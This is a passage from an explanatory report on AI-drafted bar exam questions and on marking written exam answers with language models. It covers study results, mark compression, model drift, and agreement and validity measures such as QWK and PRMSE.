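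The State Bar's executive director, Leah Wilson, said she was confident that the questions assessed candidates accurately and fairly. In its petition, the State Bar of California cited the blind panel review and the removal of every question with negative discrimination. It also reported that the 171 scored questions had a reliability of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.80 or more is desirable. With all 200 questions, reliability would have been 0.87.

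This is a reasonable defence of the multiple-choice section as a whole. AI-drafted items made up only 23 of the 171 scored questions, and the section counts for half the result, so they probably changed few results. But the reliability of the whole section is weak evidence about those 23 items, and dropping items that correlate negatively with the rest tends to raise that reliability. Seven of the 23 still had performance issues, and one had a discrimination of only 0.03. The State Bar kept some flagged questions because it needed them to cover the syllabus.

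Most objections were about how the State Bar had produced the questions. Mary Basick, an assistant dean at the University of California, Irvine, law school, was appalled that non-lawyers had used AI to draft them, according to the Associated Press' *California Bar admits it used AI to write questions* (2025). Basick also told Government Technology that the Committee of Bar Examiners and the court had approved an exam with questions drafted by Kaplan. Good item statistics would not resolve that objection, because the people entitled to approve the change never had the chance to consider it. Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, was more favourable to AI drafting, provided that experts carefully vet all its output.

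On 2 May the court approved the scoring, which allowed the results to be released. It said it "remains concerned" about how the State Bar had drafted the questions, including the undisclosed use of AI, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025).

### The firm that drafted the questions also evaluated them

Katie Moran, who specialises in bar exam preparation at the University of San Francisco, objected that the State Bar had paid ACS to assess questions that ACS itself had written. ACS also designed the review process, trained the panels and compiled their comments. After the exam, it analysed the questions, chose which to drop and recommended a pass mark. The California State Auditor concluded that combining this work created the appearance that ACS had influenced the questions, their evaluation and the scoring, and recommended separating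 the roles.

The published figures do not show clear favouritism. ACS removed all six of its own items that had negative discrimination. But it then had to remove eight more items, and chose none of its own. In criminal law, it dropped a first-year item with a discrimination of 0.04 and kept one of its own with 0.03.

ACS may have had a good reason for this choice. The first-year item was harder, with 30% of candidates answering it correctly compared with 55% for the ACS item, and the ACS item may have been needed to cover its topic. But dropping any of its own items was evidence that ACS had written a bad question, so it had an interest in the outcome. An independent analyst might have made the same choice without giving candidates a reason to doubt it. The State Bar could have cheaply arranged for a second firm to do the analysis, using the candidates' answers, the keys and the list of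 topics, but not the drafters' names.

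## Marking written answers with a language model

Marking with a language model costs very little. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) puts the price at $1 to $120 per 1,000 papers for English school exams, depending on the model. On short, structured answers, the best models agree with examiners about as well as examiners agree with one another. On essays, agreement ranges from that level to little better than chance.

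### From answer sheet to mark

Gaokao centres already scan each answer sheet and cut it into single answers for their human markers. A marking model then has to read the handwriting. A separate program can transcribe the answer first, which lets people check the transcript against the image, but diagrams and crossings-out may get lost. Alternatively, a multimodal model (one that takes images as well as text) can read and mark the answer in a single step. Its misreadings are harder to spot, so an exam authority should also have it write out what it read.

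The evidence on handwriting is mixed. In Fox and colleagues' study, 44% of the maths answers included handwriting, and the best model agreed with the examiners slightly better than the examiners agreed with each other. But those students wrote on a screen, which gives a cleaner image than a scanned sheet. On *SAGE*, Vals AI's benchmark for marking handwritten maths, the top model in October 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 56.1% accurate. The newer Opus 4.8 did slightly worse, so better general models don't automatically mark better. The two results are hard to compare because Fox and colleagues' measure gives credit for near misses and an accuracy score usually doesn't.

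Perš, Muhovič and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a complete system for marking scanned engineering quizzes in Slovenian, including hand-drawn circuits. The lecturer supplies a reference solution and a few marking rules. Software first checks for blank answers so that the models don't mark them. Several models then mark each answer independently, another combines their marks, and an ordinary program checks that the report is complete. Without the reference solution, the system gave marks that were too high.

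The instructions can cover the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) sent each Estonian exam essay to the model nine times, once for each criterion, so that a judgement about spelling could not affect one about argument. Each time, the model explained its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 3. For long maths problems, the equivalent is a mark for each step. In *SAS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for marking short answers, models have to give step marks and the cause of each error as well as a total, which makes a wrong mark easier to trace.

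Software then converts these scores to the exam's scale. Estonia's final-year exam is marked out of 60. Examiners give each of four components a level from 1 to 5, then multiply content by 5, spelling and grammar by 4, style by 2 and structure by 1. If a model marks content one level too low, the candidate loses five marks, but the same mistake on structure loses them only one. A model's average accuracy across criteria can therefore be misleading.

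### Trained markers, general models and comparison in pairs

**Training on marked answers.** In this method, which Texas uses, a model learns to reproduce the marks that people gave to a sample of answers. The sample should be answers to the question being marked, so people have to mark some answers from the live exam before the model can start.

The model also learns the habits of the people who marked the sample. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) trained models on 1,483 marks from an examiner, and they closely copied that examiner's marking pattern. Models without this training reached a quadratic weighted kappa of only 0.48 to 0.60. If the examiner was unfair to an unusual method, the trained models probably were too. An authority would do better to train on marks that several senior examiners have agreed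 on.

Even after training, a language model may make large errors on individual criteria. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports on a study by Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*. The study found that the AI's overall marks matched human marks fairly well on average, but its marks for individual criteria differed considerably.

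**A general model with a rubric** needs no training data, only the question, the rubric and preferably a model solution. The authority still needs some human-marked answers to choose the model's instructions and check its marks.

The main weakness is that the model applies its own standard, and it may also rely too heavily on the reference material. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave models false solutions to physics questions. The models' marks became less accurate because they followed the false solutions, though they still ranked the answers in roughly the right order. An error in an official mark scheme could therefore affect every candidate.

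More elaborate instructions do not always help. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), GPT-5 agreed more closely with human markers when it marked directly than when it followed a series of steps based on the curriculum. But the longer process produces reasons that people can trace to official documents, which may matter more in an appeal than a small gain in agreement.

**Comparison in pairs.** Here the model says which of two answers is better, and never gives a mark. A statistical model then finds the quality values, q, that best fit all the decisions:

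chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q_A − q_B)))

This ranks the answers but doesn't give them marks, so the authority has to include some answers whose marks it already knows. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026), written by directors of the British company No More Marking, reports that the company had used AI judges in this way for about a year by April 2026.

Models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so they should compare each pair in both orders. This method also needs many comparisons. If each of Shandong's 720,000 candidates had an essay in ten comparisons, the province would need 3.6 million, or 7.2 million to cover both orders. Results are also awkward to explain, because an essay's mark depends on which other essays the model compared it with.

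*Rank-Then-Score* (2025) combined two methods. It used one small model to compare essays in pairs and narrow down the possible scores, and another, trained on human marks, to choose among them. The paper covered English essays and essays from the HSK, China's test for foreign learners of Chinese.

### The OpRaise study

OpRaise, a project led from the University of Cambridge, tested three general models on 761 psychology essays for *AI in University Assessment*. The essays came from 125 student volunteers at three British universities, and staff had already marked them out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them without training on local examples, but the researchers used a fifth of the essays to choose the best instructions for each model. The table shows the three models' combined marks.

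| University | Same degree class as human mark | Average gap in marks | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

Across models and universities, the models gave the same class as the human markers about 35% to 65% of the time. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), the project's research paper, reports that about 36% of the Manchester essays in the test had human marks in the 60s. Someone who gave every essay 65 without reading it would therefore have matched the human class about as often as the models did at the low end of that range.

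Human markers also disagree with each other. In older studies of British psychology marking, correlations between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best model's rank correlation with human marks was within that range at Cambridge (0.67) but at or below the bottom of it at the other two universities. Each essay had only one agreed human mark, so the study could not measure how much of the model's disagreement with human marks came from inconsistent human marking.

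All three models pulled marks towards the middle. On average, their marks were about 12 too high for essays that human markers gave less than 50, and about 12 too low for essays that human markers gave a first (70 or above). When human marks for two essays differed by 10, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average.

Part of this is statistical. Some essays get a very high mark because the marker was generous, and a second human marker would also tend to give them less. If two people's marks have the same spread and correlate at 0.7, a 10-mark gap in one person's marks becomes a 7-mark gap in the other's, on average. Even at a correlation of 0.47, the gap would be 4.7 marks, so the models compressed the marks well beyond what human disagreement would explain. The models' marks were also less spread out than human marks in every comparison, with a standard deviation 46% to 83% as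 large.

Both the models and human markers gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary. In the research paper, length and density of information was the strongest predictor of both sets of marks. Measurable features of the writing, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' averaged marks but only 11.1% in human marks. Some of that gap arises because averaging three models removes random variation, but these factors still explained at least 32% of the variation in each model's own marks. Complex sentences were associated with higher marks from the models but had no detectable effect on human marks. These tendencies could disadvantage some groups of candidates and reward padding, which later sections cover.

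### What marks pulled to the middle do to a ranking

The averages in Corsi and colleagues' paper give a rough rule for the combined marks:

machine mark = 61 + 0.27 × (human mark − 63.5)

A top candidate with a human mark of 80 gets 65.5 from the model, and a weak one with 45 gets 56. They are still in the right order, but the gap between them has shrunk from 35 marks to 9.5.

If a machine's essay marks are closer together than human examiners' marks, this matters when the authority adds up marks from several papers. Suppose Ana has 80 for an essay and 60 for maths, and Ben has 60 and 75, so Ana leads by 140 to 135. If a machine marks the essays instead and gives Ana 65.5 and Ben 60.1, Ben leads by almost 10. The essay officially counts as much as maths but has much less influence on the ranking, so candidates who are strongest in writing lose out.

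Narrowing the gap between marks also makes the ranking on the essay alone less accurate, because individual machine marks scatter around the average. If that scatter has a standard deviation of 4, two essays that are really 10 marks apart come out in the wrong order about 4% of the time when the gap stays at 10, and about 32% of the time when it shrinks to 2.7.

An authority can stretch the machine's marks to match the spread of human marks, but this also enlarges the errors. Corsi and colleagues had to stretch the combined marks by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. For Claude, adding 3.9 marks to every essay reduced the average error from 7.4 to 6.7, but also stretching the marks raised it to 7.6. Stretching may still be worthwhile in an exam that adds up several papers, because it restores the essay's weight in the total, though it cannot correct the ranking of the essays.

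Explicitly instructing the three models to use more of the scale did not improve any of them either, and it made Claude less accurate.

### Results from school and entrance exams

Fox and colleagues report much better results. They collected 32,534 answers to mock papers for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16, and had two examiners mark each one. Every model got the same short prompt. For each subject, the table shows the model with the highest average quadratic weighted kappa with the two examiners.

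| Subject | Best model | Model with examiners | Examiners with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The results call for caution because the researchers work for Medly AI, the company that supplied the mock papers. Choosing the best model after seeing the results also makes the models look slightly better than they are, and the English result is based on eight questions. But the sample is large, and most of the models tested marked maths and science about as consistently as a second examiner.

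The kind of answer being marked explains some of the difference from OpRaise. Yeadon and colleagues had models mark several kinds of physics work. On structured questions, the models ranked answers in much the same order as human markers did (a rank correlation above 0.6). On 55 scripts of five short essays each, the correlation was near zero. Showing the models sample essays with marks brought their average mark close to the human average but did not improve their ranking. The structured answers were typed and came from older AI models, so real students' work could be harder to mark. The essay result is also uncertain, because there were only 55 scripts and the human marks were imperfect.

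A precise rubric helps a model mark written answers. In *Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Examinations with LLMs* (Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra, 2026), GPT-4o marked 1,016 answers to a geography question from Finland's school-leaving exam. Candidates had to describe three types of rainfall, each worth one point for the name, up to three for how it forms and one for where it occurs. On 75% of answers, the model's mark out of 15 was within 2 points of the official one. Giving every answer 10 would have come that close on at most about 60%. Translating the answers into English first raised the model's figure from 75% to 85%, so part of the problem was the language. Newer models may have less trouble with Finnish.

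The Estonian rubric leaves more to judgement, such as whether a title is "captivating". Karjus and colleagues used 781 year 9 essays and 764 year 12 essays from a national trial exam in 2024. Depending on the model, 46% to 68% of the year 9 totals fell within the range of the two human markers, compared with 36% to 55% in year 12, where the exam expects more abstract argument. These figures overstate agreement, because the researchers added up the lower human score on each criterion to get the bottom of the range and the higher score to get the top, which can make the range wider than the gap between the two markers' totals. GPT-4.1 gave year 12 essays 4.7 points too many out of 27, and stricter instructions only reduced this to 4.3.

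A scorer trained on human marks, using counts of errors and other features, did better than the general models on the more mechanical criteria of punctuation, spelling and formatting. It could give fractions of a point, which makes it easier to get close to the human mark, but its advantage was large enough that a separate error checker looks worthwhile.

The range of ability among candidates probably matters too. The GCSE answers covered the full range of attainment, and it is easier to rank very good and very bad answers than to separate undergraduates who mostly score between 50 and 75. Gaokao candidates may also be hard to separate, because thousands of them are only a few marks apart.

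Models mark too harshly in some studies and too generously in others. OpRaise's models were harsh on average, but *Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems* (2026) found that AI systems gave higher marks than people did, again with less spread. The narrow spread may therefore be a more persistent problem than harshness or generosity.

There is little evidence on how well language models mark Chinese exam answers. 苏 and colleagues studied gaokao maths scripts but did not test whether AI gives the right marks. 瞿, 叶 and colleagues (2026) found in *大语言模型作文评价反馈质量的实证分析* that models' feedback on essays often treated the theme superficially and polished the writing too much. Superficial treatment of the theme would be a serious weakness in marking an essay like Jiangsu's in 2026 if depth of thought separates the top band from the one below.

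### Choosing which answers people mark

In hybrid marking, the authority has to decide which answers to send to human markers. It can easily pick out blank, unreadable and off-topic answers, but finding the answers that a model has marked wrongly is much harder.

A general model's stated confidence in its marks may not be useful. Corsi and colleagues asked the models how confident they were in each mark and found the replies uninformative. A trained engine like the one in Texas estimates confidence differently, so an authority would have to test its estimates separately.

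As with answer keys, checking for disagreement between models does not reveal the errors they share. The three OpRaise models all erred in the same direction on 63% of essays, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate.

Sending people the essays with the machine's highest and lowest marks would also miss many of the best essays, because the models often give those ordinary marks. And if people mark only some of the answers, a student's mark depends partly on whether a person or the machine happens to mark it. If OpRaise's compression applied to a 60-mark school essay, an essay that deserves 48 would get 48 from a person and about 39 from the machine. That difference is worth more than 2,000 places in the crowded part of Heilongjiang's ranking.

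A safer arrangement is to have a person mark every essay and use the machine as the second marker. Under the earlier rule, a third marker reads any essay where the first two differ by more than 5 marks, so the essay worth 48 gets a third reading. But an essay that a person gives 42 would get about 37.7 from the machine. The gap is within the limit, so the candidate gets the average, 39.8, and loses about two marks without anyone noticing. The authority could avoid this by using the machine's mark only to trigger a second human reading and leaving it out of the average.

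That arrangement needs enough people for the extra readings. In Estonia, two people mark each essay, and a third reads it if their marks differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third reading. That share could be considerably higher with a machine that compresses marks into a narrower range. The authority should also have people mark a random sample, since every other rule for choosing essays to check depends on guessing where the errors are.

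### Repeat marking and model updates

Models can be very consistent when they mark the same essay again. OpRaise had them re-mark a sample over five days at their least random setting. Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Most human markers could not match that consistency. Even so, in a province with 720,000 candidates, GPT-5.4's 16% rate of changed marks would affect about 115,000 essays. An authority can reduce the variation by averaging several runs, but this does not correct errors that the model repeats every time.

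Changes in the instructions matter more. OpRaise tested 27 versions that differed in the detail of the rubric, the information about typical marks and the order of reasoning. Across them, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, Claude's from 10.5 to 11.7 and GPT-5.4's from 8.8 to 9.5. The full rubric made Gemini less accurate and helped neither of the others. No version was best for all three models, or for any one model at all three universities, although the samples were too small to identify each university's best version reliably. An authority should choose its wording by testing it on answers that people have already marked, then keep it unchanged until marking ends.

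A company that runs a model online can also change it without telling users. Han and Zheng (2026), in *AI and human scoring for postgraduate writing*, found that an AI marker's scores changed mildly over time. Even a better model can cause unfairness if it replaces the old one in the middle of a marking season. Suppose the old version marks essays 4 marks too low, so the authority adds 4 to each. If the new version marks only 1 too low and the authority still adds 4, every essay it marks gets 3 marks more than an equally good one marked before the change.

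The best protection is for the authority to run a fixed copy of the model on its own machines. This would also suit Chinese marking centres such as Chongqing's, which 新华网 reports keeps scanned answers inside a closed network. An authority that uses an outside company should at least insist on a fixed version for the whole season.

The authority should also test the model during marking. Guangdong's system already tests its human markers with sample scripts at random, and they can continue only if they pass, according to 林. An authority could have the model re-mark the same few hundred secret answers every day and stop if the average or the spread changes. Marking answers from all schools in random order would prevent a change from affecting only one district. If the model changes, the authority should re-mark every answer with a single version, because correcting only the later marks requires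 knowing exactly when the change happened and how it affected each kind of answer.

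## Checking machine marks against human marks

Before a model's marks count, an exam authority needs evidence that they are good enough, usually from comparing them with human marks. This comparison can easily mislead. A model can agree with people on almost nine answers in ten without ever awarding the top mark. People also disagree with one another, so a model that is "as good as a human marker" may still be poor.

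### Running the comparison

ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) sets out a procedure that an exam authority could follow. It starts with a sample of answers that reflects everyone who takes the exam, across the full range of ability. Very high and very low marks are rare, so the authority can include extra answers at both ends and adjust for this when it calculates averages. If 2% of candidates deserve the top mark, a random sample of 500 answers would contain about ten top answers, too few to show how the machine marks them. Answers from a trial that didn't count are a poor substitute for answers from the real exam, because the students may not have tried hard.

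Two people then mark each answer independently, without seeing the machine's mark. With only one human mark, the authority can't tell whether a difference between the human and machine marks is due to a machine error.

The authority uses some of these answers to tune the machine and keeps the rest sealed until the model and its instructions are final. Choosing between instructions counts as tuning, because if the authority tries 20 versions on the same answers and reports the best result, some of that result is luck. OpRaise avoided this by using a separate fifth of its essays to choose its instructions.

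Everyone involved, including the company selling the system, should agree on the standard the system must meet before seeing the results. The authority then compares machine and human marks on single answers, on whole papers and for separate groups of candidates. The next section covers the group comparisons.

ETS describes several options, depending on how strong the evidence for the machine's marks is. If the evidence is strong, the final mark can be an average of the machine's mark and a person's. If it is less clear, the machine can serve as a check, with a large gap between the two marks leading to another human reading. If it is weak, only people should mark. Using only the machine requires further evidence, including a tested way to catch unusual answers.

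This timetable is hard to fit into the gaokao, where results come out less than three weeks after the first paper. A province would have to do most of the work on old answers, then repeat a smaller comparison on the new ones before any machine mark counted. The repeat would be necessary because a system that marks one question well may mark another badly. In one of ETS's case studies, agreement between machine and human marks on five questions from the same test ranged from 0.50 to 0.86 on the scale explained below.

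### Exact agreement, QWK and SMD

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which the machine and a person give the same mark. A gap of one mark lowers it as much as a gap of ten, and it is high whenever most answers deserve the same mark.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) deals with both problems. According to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), it is the most common measure in research on essay marking by language models. The formula is

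QWK = 1 − Σ(w·O) / Σ(w·E)

For each pair of marks, O is the number of answers that received that pair, E is the number expected by chance, and w is the square of the gap between the two marks. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance.

The standardised mean difference (SMD) shows whether the machine is harsh or generous overall:

SMD = (average machine mark − average human mark) / standard deviation of the human marks

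In this invented example, a person and a machine have both marked 1,000 answers out of 3.

| Human mark | Machine gives 0 | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 | Machine gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 10 | 370 | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 330 | 0 | 350 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 190 | 410 | 400 | 0 | 1,000 |

The human and machine marks agree exactly on 880 answers, or 88%. The other 120 are all one mark apart, so w is 1 for each and Σ(w·O) is 120. E for a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 1,000. For a human mark of 3 and a machine mark of 0, E is 50 × 190 / 1,000 = 9.5 and w is 3² = 9, so the cell adds 85.5 to Σ(w·E). Over all cells, Σ(w·E) is 1,235, so QWK is 1 − 120/1,235 = 0.90. The average marks are 1.21 and 1.25, which gives an SMD of −0.05.

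These figures are excellent on the conventional scale used in *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), where a QWK of 0.80 or more is "almost perfect". But the machine marked down all 50 of the best answers, and no candidate can get full marks from it. This barely lowers QWK because few candidates are affected and each loses only one mark.

The bottom row of human marks shows the fault at once, so an authority should look at the whole table as well as the summary figures. It should also check that the first marker wasn't just generous. The machine gave none of those 50 answers a 3, so if a second human marker gave 35 of them a 3, the machine is at fault.

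A milder version of this happened in another ETS case study, where essays were marked from 1 to 5. The machine agreed with human markers almost as well as two people agreed with each other (QWK of 0.78 and 0.79). But the machine gave fewer 1s and 5s, and its marks had a standard deviation of 0.75, compared with 0.96 for human marks. The final mark in that test was the average of the machine's mark and a person's, which would have halved the effect on the best and worst essays.

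QWK also depends on how much the candidates' true marks vary. Suppose a machine and a person each make independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 marks. If the candidates' true marks have a standard deviation of 10, QWK is about 10² / (10² + 3²) = 0.92. If the standard deviation is only 4, QWK falls to about 0.64, even though the machine is just as accurate. An authority that tests a machine on students of all abilities will therefore overestimate its QWK on a selective exam, where candidates are more alike.

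### Where the thresholds come from

The usual thresholds come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, a 2012 paper by Williamson, Xi and Breyer of ETS. The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between machine and human marks should be at least 0.70 and less than 0.10 below the QWK between two human markers. The standardized mean difference (SMD) between machine and human marks should be smaller than 0.15 in either direction. ETS also mentions a stricter SMD limit of 0.10.

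The figure of 0.70 comes from a rule of thumb about correlations. As *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains, a correlation of 0.70 means that the machine's marks account for about half the variation in the human marks (0.70² = 0.49). That is a reasonable minimum for a research tool, but there is no obvious reason it should be enough for a university entrance exam.

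ETS says that no single threshold suits every exam, and that the standard should rise with the stakes and with the machine's share of the total score. In the case study with five questions, four had a QWK below 0.70. On three of those four, human markers agreed with one another less than the machine agreed with them, and ETS had no major concerns about two of the three. On the fourth, the machine agreed with human markers far less than they agreed with one another (0.50 against 0.85). ETS dropped that question, partly because its wording was troublesome.

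These cases show the main weakness of QWK, which is that it mixes the machine's errors with those of the human markers. ETS therefore prefers a measure called the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It compares the machine's mark with an answer's "true" mark, meaning the average it would get if every trained marker read it:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between machine mark and true mark) / (variance of true marks)

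Nobody can observe the true mark, but two human marks per answer are enough to estimate human marking error and remove it from the calculation. ETS treats a PRMSE below 0.70 as very limited evidence that the machine measures the right thing, and a value above 0.95 as meaning that machine and human marks are practically interchangeable.

PRMSE is a better measure, but it would not have revealed the missing top mark either. If two people's marks correlate at 0.9, the machine in the table has a PRMSE of about 0.92. The measures can also appear to conflict, as with an item Casabianca and colleagues mention that has a QWK of 0.86, an SMD of 0.01 and a PRMSE of only 0.25. By their formulas, a single set of marks can't produce all three figures, so the figures probably come from different samples or rounding. An authority that sees such a conflict should find the cause before relying on any of the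 measures.

### How well people agree

The best published figures on human markers in national exams come from England. In *Marking consistency metrics*, a report for Ofqual, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million marks from live exams in 2017, nearly all on answers that senior examiners had already marked. As noted earlier, they found that grades match a senior examiner's 96% of the time in maths and about half the time in English language and literature.

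Studies in several countries have found that markers give exactly the same mark on six-mark questions between 46% and 75% of the time. Markers in England are within that range, with agreement in geography close to the bottom of it.

In *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, concluded from Ofqual's figures that about 200,000 A-level grades and 1.3 million GCSE grades a year are wrong. "Wrong" is a strong word, because Rhead and colleagues point out that some answers have more than one defensible mark and exam boards record only one. Even so, a candidate who would have got a higher grade from a different marker still loses out.

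Reviews of marking find a much higher error rate. They found a marking error in 198,880 of the 513,045 papers and other exam components reviewed from summer 2025, or 38.8%, according to Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?*. Schools tend to request reviews when a mark looks too low, so this rate is a poor guide to the rest of the 17 million scripts that Ofqual counted that summer.

### Is matching people enough?

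Matching the agreement between human markers is, in one way, too easy a target for a machine. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, points out that researchers often compare a machine with the average of two people's marks, which contains less error than either mark alone and so is easier to agree with. In one of Uto's simulations with inconsistent markers, two people agreed with each other at 0.68. Against their average, a machine whose errors were as large as one person's would reach 0.75, and a perfect machine 0.90. A machine that reached 0.70 would therefore exceed the agreement between the two people while marking less accurately than one person.

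The same reasoning can make a machine look better. In the GCSE study described earlier, two English examiners had an agreement of 0.65. A marker who always gave the true mark would have an agreement of only about √0.65 = 0.81 with either examiner, because the examiner would still make errors. The best model's 0.75 was therefore close to that maximum, provided the model didn't share the examiners' mistakes.

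If the examiners all overrate neat but shallow essays, a machine that does the same gets a higher quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) than one that marks them correctly. An authority can reduce this risk by having senior examiners discuss part of the sample and agree on its marks.

A more basic objection is that the same amount of error can do different kinds of harm. ETS expects a human marker's errors to be unrelated to anything else about the candidate, but says a machine's may not be. For example, a machine's errors may all affect candidates who write in a particular way, and QWK can be the same as if the errors were spread randomly across candidates.

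A language model may mark a question badly even when human markers agree closely on it. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled 890 results from language models marking ten short-answer questions and found that some of the questions people marked most easily were the hardest for the models.

### Small errors near a cut score

An average measure like QWK also hides where the errors matter. Suppose a million candidates take an exam marked out of 750, and their totals have a standard deviation of 100. Near the middle, about 4,000 candidates are on each mark. A machine marks the 60-mark essay with no overall bias, but its errors have a standard deviation of 4 marks, so the average error is about 3.2 marks in one direction or the other. If the cut score is near the middle, then

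candidates on the wrong side ≈ candidates per mark × average size of error = 4,000 × 3.2 = 12,800 per million

About half of the misclassified candidates miss a result they deserved, and the rest get one they didn't deserve. A candidate whose true total is one mark above the cut score has a 40% chance of scoring below it, compared with under 1% for a candidate ten marks above.

This machine would easily pass the usual test. If the true essay marks have a standard deviation of 8, and the examiner's errors, like the machine's, have a standard deviation of 4, the QWK between the machine's marks and the examiner's is about 8² / (8² + 4²) = 0.80.

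Human examiners also put candidates on the wrong side of the cutoff. If two examiners with errors of this size each mark the essay and the candidate gets the average, about 9,000 candidates per million are misplaced. Replacing both examiners with the machine would add about 3,700 per million. An authority could publish this increase, which families would find much easier to understand than a kappa.

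The effect of a marking error also depends on how the cut score is set. If the machine marks every essay one mark too low, about 4,000 more candidates per million fail an exam with a fixed pass mark. If the cut score depends on the number of places, as in Henan, the cut score also falls by one mark and nobody's result changes.

Errors that repeat across a candidate's answers do more damage than independent ones. Rhead and colleagues assume that errors on different questions are independent, which is reasonable when different people mark them. If the error on each of four essays has a standard deviation of 4 marks, independent errors give a total with a standard deviation of 8 marks. If a single model makes the same error on all four essays, the standard deviation of the total is 16, and the number of candidates on the wrong side of a boundary doubles from about 25,000 per million to about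 50,000. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* makes the related point that the usual agreement thresholds may allow too much inaccuracy when an exam has many written questions.

Casabianca and colleagues measured the effect with real marks from 11,532 schoolchildren who took an English test that sorts them into four levels. They replaced one person's marks on a single written question with a machine's. The question carried under 5% of the marks, and the machine was very accurate, with a PRMSE of 0.99. Even so, 0.68% of the children changed level, or 6,800 per million. In a shortened test, where the question carried 8.7% of the marks, 11,900 per million changed level.

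The researchers then added random errors to the machine's marks. One degraded version still met all the usual thresholds, with a QWK of 0.74, which was less than 0.10 below human agreement, a very small difference in averages and a PRMSE of 0.70. On the shortened test, it changed the level of 32,600 children per million. A second person's marks would have changed some levels too, so these weren't all machine errors. But the increase from 11,900 to 32,600 came entirely from errors on one question that the thresholds allowed.

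### The validity argument

Agreement between machine and human marks can't show that either markers or machine are assessing the right thing. To show that, an exam authority needs a validity argument, which is reasoning that connects the candidate's answer to the decision based on the score, with evidence for each step. For a university entrance essay, the steps might be that the mark follows the rubric, that the candidate would get a similar mark on another topic, that the score reflects writing ability, and that writing ability is a fair basis for awarding places. Machine marking directly affects the first step, but a failure there undermines the later ones.

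The main professional guide is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three American organisations publish it jointly, representing education researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and specialists in educational measurement (NCME). The guide lists five kinds of validity evidence, which the table applies to a machine that marks essays.

| Evidence about | Question for the authority | Possible check |
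|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the marks cover everything in the rubric and nothing else? | Specialists compare essays that got the same machine mark |
| Response processes | Does the machine respond to the qualities that the rubric rewards? | Weaken an essay's argument but keep its style, and see whether the mark falls |
| Internal structure | Do marks for different criteria fit together as they should? | See whether the machine's marks for spelling and argument rise and fall together more than people's do |
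| Relations to other variables | Do the marks go with other evidence of ability? | Correlate machine marks and human marks with the candidates' other papers |
| Consequences | What happens because a machine does the marking? | Study how teaching changes and who gains or loses places |

The fourth check is easy to run for a national exam because the authority already has every candidate's results in other subjects. If human essay marks correlate with the rest of the Chinese paper at 0.5 and machine marks at 0.35, the machine marks probably fail to reflect something that human markers notice. A higher correlation for the machine would be harder to interpret, because its marks might reflect general fluency rather than the quality of the essay.

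Language models make the second kind of evidence harder to collect. Unlike older essay scorers, a language model has no list of weighted features to inspect, and the reasons it gives for a mark may not be what produced it. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) argue that generative AI therefore needs more validity evidence than older systems did.

The *Standards* are American guidance, not law, and Chinese exam authorities have no duty to follow them. They are still useful as a list of what to ask for. The current edition dates from 2014, before modern language models, and has been free to read since 2021, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced that the three organisations had appointed a committee to lead a revision. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle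 and colleagues, reported that requests from people in the field included standards for AI and automation.

### Checks during live marking

A machine that passed its checks in May can still mark badly in June, because the questions are new or because its supplier has changed the model. English exam boards monitor their human markers with seeds, the pre-marked answers described earlier, which typically make up about 5% of the answers a marker sees. Rhead and colleagues warn that a board could make its markers look better by choosing seeds that are easy to mark. Seeds should cover the whole range from zero to full marks and include some answers that are hard to mark.

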